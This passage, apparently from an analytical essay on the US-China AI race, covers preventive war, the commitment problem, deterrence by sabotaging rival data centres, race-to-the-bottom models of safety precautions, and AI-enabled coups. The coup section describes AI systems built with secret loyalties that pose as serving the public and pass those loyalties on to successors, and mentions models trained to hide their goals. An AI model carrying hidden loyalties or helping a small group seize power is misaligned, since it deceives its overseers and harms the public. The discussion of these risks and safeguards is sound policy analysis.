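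Factory managers had little reason to want computers either. The state judged them on meeting output targets, and they risked missing a target if they stopped work to install a new system. Accurate records would also have revealed the spare materials they hid from the planners. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union had at most a few hundred thousand personal computers, while Americans had tens of millions. The Soviet economy had many other weaknesses, so computers did not decide the Cold War. But the case is a warning for any government that expects to benefit from a technology mainly by controlling it.

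These are only a few cases, and Ding chose several of them because they are the industrial revolutions his theory is meant to explain. He has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, which would favour the United States. China's government has since centred its AI policy on adoption, so his judgement may be out of date.

### Does winning the race bring dominance?

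Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon from 2021 to 2023, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs) that neither the United States nor China can dominate AI. He objects that Trump's Action Plan treats it as a contest with one finish line and one winner, like the space race or the nuclear build-up.

The evidence so far mostly supports his view. Chinese laboratories are only months behind despite having far less compute, and each country needs supplies that the other controls.

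History also gives reasons to doubt that a technological lead makes others obey. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet in those years the Soviet Union imposed communist governments on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin. In Afghanistan, the United States had better technology than the Taliban but withdrew in 2021 after 20 years. In both cases American leaders were unwilling to use all the force they had. Aschenbrenner would answer that superintelligence is easier to use than an atomic bomb because it could disable an enemy's weapons without destroying cities. If so, the comparison with atomic bombs is weaker, but leaders would still have to trust that every weapon had been disabled, and a single mistake could lead to nuclear war.

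The best reply to both Ding and Kahl is that AI, unlike an electric motor, can help design its successor, so a small lead could grow. AI might also speed up adoption, the slow part of Ding's account, so that what once took 40 years takes five. A firm that adopted electricity had to find engineers and redesign its building, but an AI agent could rewrite a company's software and teach its staff.

Faster adoption would not necessarily favour the leader, because a rival could use cheap AI agents in the same way. The leader would gain most if it kept its best systems to itself, but then its own hospitals and factories could not use them either. The US government faced this choice in June 2026, when its order to keep Anthropic's best models from foreigners also cut off American businesses. Such caution is justified on Aschenbrenner's theory, but on Ding's it wastes time that firms need to learn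 how to use the technology.

Some work would also stay slow however good the models became. Power plants take years to build, drug trials have to wait for results in patients, and a robot factory needs machines and materials before it can make its first robot. Self-improvement would probably bring quick advantages in software, hacking and weapons design, and slower ones in the wider economy. A country could then be far ahead in military technology for a few years without becoming much richer than its rivals.

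Either side could still be right, and the gap between the leading laboratories and their followers should help show which. If self-improvement gives the leader a lasting advantage, the gap should widen, even though followers can copy published methods and train on the answers its models give. Amodei and Aschenbrenner both expect it to widen.

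## What dangers follow if a declining power relies on AI?

If the leading country pulled steadily further ahead in AI, its rivals would have a reason to stop it while they still could. Political scientists use the term preventive war for a war that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. The state usually expected to start one is a declining power that sees a rival catching up. But if a declining power recovered its lead through AI, its rival would have the worse prospects, so either side might attack.

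### Why promises fail when power shifts

War harms both sides, so two governments that agree on who would probably win should both do better by making a deal that reflects those odds. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon explains that they may still fight because no authority above states can enforce the deal, and a state that is growing stronger will later have a reason to break it. Fearon calls this a commitment problem.

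Suppose a declining state and a rising rival both want the revenue of a port, worth 1 a year for two years. If they go to war, the winner keeps the port for both years. The declining state would win with probability 0.8 this year but only 0.3 next year, and war would cost it 0.2. Then

value of fighting now = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 = 1.4.

To keep the peace, the most the rival can give up this year is the whole revenue, worth 1. Next year the declining state could expect only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from a war, so the rival would need to offer it no more than that. Then

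value of peace = 1 + 0.1 = 1.1.

The rival would gladly promise more. If it could guarantee 0.5 next year, peace would be worth 1.5 to the declining state, and both would be better off than if they fought. But next year the rival could offer 0.1 instead, and the declining state would have to accept it. Both governments can work this out in advance, so the promise is worthless and the declining state attacks. Neither government has to be aggressive or mistaken for this to happen. As Fearon points out, the declining state fears the peace it would have to accept later, rather than a later attack by its rival.

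Peace can hold if power shifts less. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.7, the rival would have to leave it 0.5 next year, and peace could be worth 1.5. The break-even point is a fall to 0.6. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives the general rule that war becomes unavoidable when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received what it could secure by fighting.

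The example gives the rising state all the bargaining power, as Fearon's model does. In Powell's model the declining state makes the offers. If war also cost the rival 0.2, the rival could expect only 0.5 from fighting next year, so the declining state could demand the other 0.5 and would prefer peace. It would attack only if its chance of winning next year were below 0.2. Preventive war therefore requires a large and sudden shift in power. According to Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, economic growth rarely produces one. He and Alexandre Debs argue that most such shifts come from military investment, and that a state would not make the investment if its rivals could see it, because it would expect them to attack.

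### How declining powers have behaved

Fearon's main historical example is 1914. German leaders feared that Russia's army was growing too strong, and Austrian leaders feared that a stronger Russia would unsettle their empire by backing Slavic movements in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise later. Fearon thinks this fear made German leaders more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself, because they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

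Most declining great powers have instead retrenched, meaning that they cut their spending or commitments or relied more on allies. *Graceful Decline?* (2011), by Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent, examines 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in rank, and finds retrenchment in 11 to 15 of them, depending on how one reads the doubtful cases. Britain retrenched after 1900, when it allied with Japan, settled its disputes with France and brought warships home. Six of the retrenching powers later recovered their rank, but no power that did not retrench recovered. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Both claims can be true, because Taylor considered only wars and many declines end without one.

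These cases are a good reason not to expect the United States to attack China just because American power is declining. They are less reassuring about AI, because those powers had years to adjust, whereas superintelligence might change the balance of power in months. Faith in AI could also discourage retrenchment, since a government that expects technology to restore its lead has less reason to give up commitments it can no longer sustain.

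### Would AI shift power fast enough?

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. It argues that a country that developed superintelligence alone would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage, and could then break any treaty without fear of punishment. A rival might let that country win in return for a share of the new wealth, but could not rely on receiving it. Secrecy adds to the danger, because satellites can show the size of a data centre but not what the AI inside it can do. The essay suggests making promises believable through better lie detection and AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others.

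Fearon himself doubts that AI would upset the balance so completely. His chapter appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research institute RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. A country that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would have to succeed at the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal. The rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and disconnect its systems from outside networks. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

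If he is right, no government has a good reason to start a war over AI. But Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe, and a government could attack out of fear of a weapon that would never have worked. According to the newsletter Import AI, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a RAND study, concluded that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, and expect whoever gets it first to stay ahead. Aschenbrenner's case for winning the race rests on much the same expectations, so the danger of an attack grows as more officials in Washington or Beijing accept it.

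### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) try to make this danger manageable. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of Scale AI. They expect rivals to sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack and survive the retaliation.

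The threats would range in severity from spying and cyberattacks to the bombing of data centres. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are easy targets because data centres are too large and hot to hide underground, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply of chips is fragile. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions two precedents, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War.

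Critics have objected to nearly every part of the proposal, including the difficulty of knowing when to act. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* warns that there is no obvious threshold for an attack, so each country would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia". In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold writes that a sudden advance could catch a government off guard. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of MIRI, a Californian institute that favours halting frontier AI, argues that deterrence depends on a stage of progress that outsiders can detect early enough to prevent the next one. He fears that once AI could improve itself without human help, the final stage might take only days or weeks.

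Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have never said exactly which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and no country has tried to find out. The comparison is weakened by a difference in visibility, since everyone would notice an attack on a power grid, but a laboratory could let AI redesign itself without any outward sign.

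Another group of critics, led by Iskander Rehman of RAND, doubts that the threat would deter anyone. They argue that a government would lose its project whether it stopped or a rival destroyed it, so it might as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still slow a determined government, which would have to spend heavily on protection. But better protection could make the situation worse. *Against racing to AGI* points out that if AI made data centres safe from hackers and saboteurs, a rival would lose these milder options and could stop a project only with missiles.

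The strongest point in favour of MAIM is that governments would be tempted to sabotage each other's AI projects even without it, and talks about what each would tolerate could prevent some mistakes. This is a reason to hold the talks, but it doesn't show that the threats would keep the peace. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, prefer to make a country's AI industry hard to cripple, so that an attack would achieve little. They take the idea from the Cold War, when missiles that could survive a first strike reduced the pressure to strike first.

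### Why competitors cut precautions

A government that fears losing first place may also accept more danger from its own AI. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates and extends. In their model, several teams race to build a powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions take time, so a team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the highest score wins.

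The winner's level of precaution is also the chance that its AI is safe. If the AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much a team minds losing. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice is

precautions = lead over the second team / e, up to a maximum of 1.

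Suppose the lead is 0.3 and e is 0.5. The leader then sets its precautions at 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent chance of disaster. If it took more precautions, the second team would overtake it. At 0.6, the second team would have to cut its own precautions below 0.3 to win, and winning would then be worth less than 0.3 to it. Losing is worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the second team gains nothing by overtaking. If e rises to 1, the leader's precautions fall to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent, although no team's capability has changed.

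A bigger lead makes the leader safer, which is Aschenbrenner's argument for getting far ahead. More teams make the race more dangerous, because the best two are then likely to be closer together. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the model gives these average chances of disaster:

| | Losing is worth half as much as winning (e = 0.5) | Losing is as bad as a disaster (e = 1) |
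|---|---|---|
| Two teams | 42% | 67% |
| Five teams | 67% | 83% |

The model assumes that a team without precautions always causes a disaster and that precautions always slow a team down, so these results are not forecasts, but they are useful for showing which factors matter. A government that describes second place as national ruin raises e, and so does a company that tells its staff a Chinese victory would end democracy.

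Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, which complicates the case for transparency as a way to prevent war. Sarah Kreps thinks a fast, open race could be safer than years of uncertainty about what rivals can do, but Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks speed itself leads companies to neglect safety and security.

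Later models disagree about whether a shared danger would make rivals more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it would not, however large the catastrophe, because a country that stayed out of the race would suffer just as much from a disaster its rival caused. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and find it harder to hold back if they can hide their progress. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, and Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also think countries could restrain themselves out of self-interest. Much depends on whether one side's restraint makes the other more likely to hold back.

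Evidence from outside the models is limited. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a simplified AI race, and those who fell behind turned to unsafe development. A declining power might do the same, but a game is weak evidence about governments. In 2024 several senior safety researchers left OpenAI, complaining that it put product launches ahead of safety. But Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026 despite the competition.

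Competitors could also agree on precautions so that none of them loses by being careful. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of leading American technology companies signed a voluntary accord that includes common safety standards and independent audits (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The accord does not cover Chinese laboratories, and within days Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). American companies may now find it easier to be careful because they are watching each other, but they can still point to China as a reason to hurry.

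### How a small group could seize power

Even if a country won the AI race without a war or an accident, somebody would have to command the winning systems. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the British research group Forethought, examines how a few people, or even one, could use advanced AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. Coups are rare in mature democracies because they need soldiers, and soldiers mostly stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. The study identifies three ways AI could remove that obstacle.

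- **Loyalty to one leader:** Officials could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey a single person. This goes further than the gradual loss of citizens' influence, because a leader could do it deliberately and quickly.
- **Secret loyalties:** Somebody inside an AI project could build systems that appear to serve the public but really serve him. Those systems could pass the hidden loyalty on to the next generation, and eventually to military systems.
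- **Exclusive access:** A few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons design while everyone else had something much weaker.

The study concerns AI that outperforms top human experts, and much of it is reasoning about systems that did not exist when it was published. Researchers had already trained models to hide their goals, but the deception was still crude and easy to discover. The argument about loyalty to one leader is less speculative, since a head of state already commands the army and could reasonably ask why its machines should not obey him. Forethought expects people to be least careful about this in a crisis, when fear of a foreign enemy makes safeguards seem dispensable. A government that believes its country is in decline is more likely to think it faces such a crisis.

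Forethought's main safeguard is to preserve several independent groups that can check each other. It recommends that AI developers train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders test them for hidden loyalties, apply security rules to their own executives, and share their best systems with more than one body. It also recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, give legislators the expertise to supervise it, and make sure that nobody can direct enough of it to seize power. Forethought admits that a strong leader could remove many of these protections, so it wants them in place before anyone has the opportunity.

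### One state project or several companies

The race model supports merging rival American laboratories, because they would no longer race each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* adds that dividing the same resources among more competitors shifts them towards speed. But China would still be in the race, and it might see a state project as a bid for domination. In the table, going from five teams to two cuts the average chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent if enmity stays at 0.5. If the merger raises enmity to 1, the chance stays at 67 per cent.

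Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang oppose an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they expect rivals to try to stop it. A single project would also be an obvious target. Several companies may seem less threatening, but a foreign government would find it harder to monitor them all, and Washington would find it harder to make promises on their behalf.

The risk of a coup is the clearest argument against central control of AI. Forethought considers this risk significantly higher if only one project is building frontier AI, because nobody outside it has comparable systems to test its work. The project's leader, or the president who appointed him, would have all three advantages in the study. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralisation unless other dangers make it necessary.

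Private control does not remove the risk. Forethought thinks that secret loyalties are most likely to come from company leaders, who have great power over their firms and answer to few people. A company far ahead of its competitors could be as dangerous as a state project and harder for voters to influence. Competition protects the public only while several companies stay close together, which also makes each of them more tempted to cut precautions.

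The most promising arrangements therefore keep several developers but limit what they compete on. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would set common standards and make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Companies that joined would keep access to government contracts and other valuable markets. They prefer this to an ordinary arms-control treaty, which they think would fail because inspectors would have to see too many commercial and military secrets.

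In late 2026 the United States still has several leading AI companies, but its government has weakened one of the checks they provide. Forethought wants developers to write limits on government use into their contracts, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic made doing so riskier.
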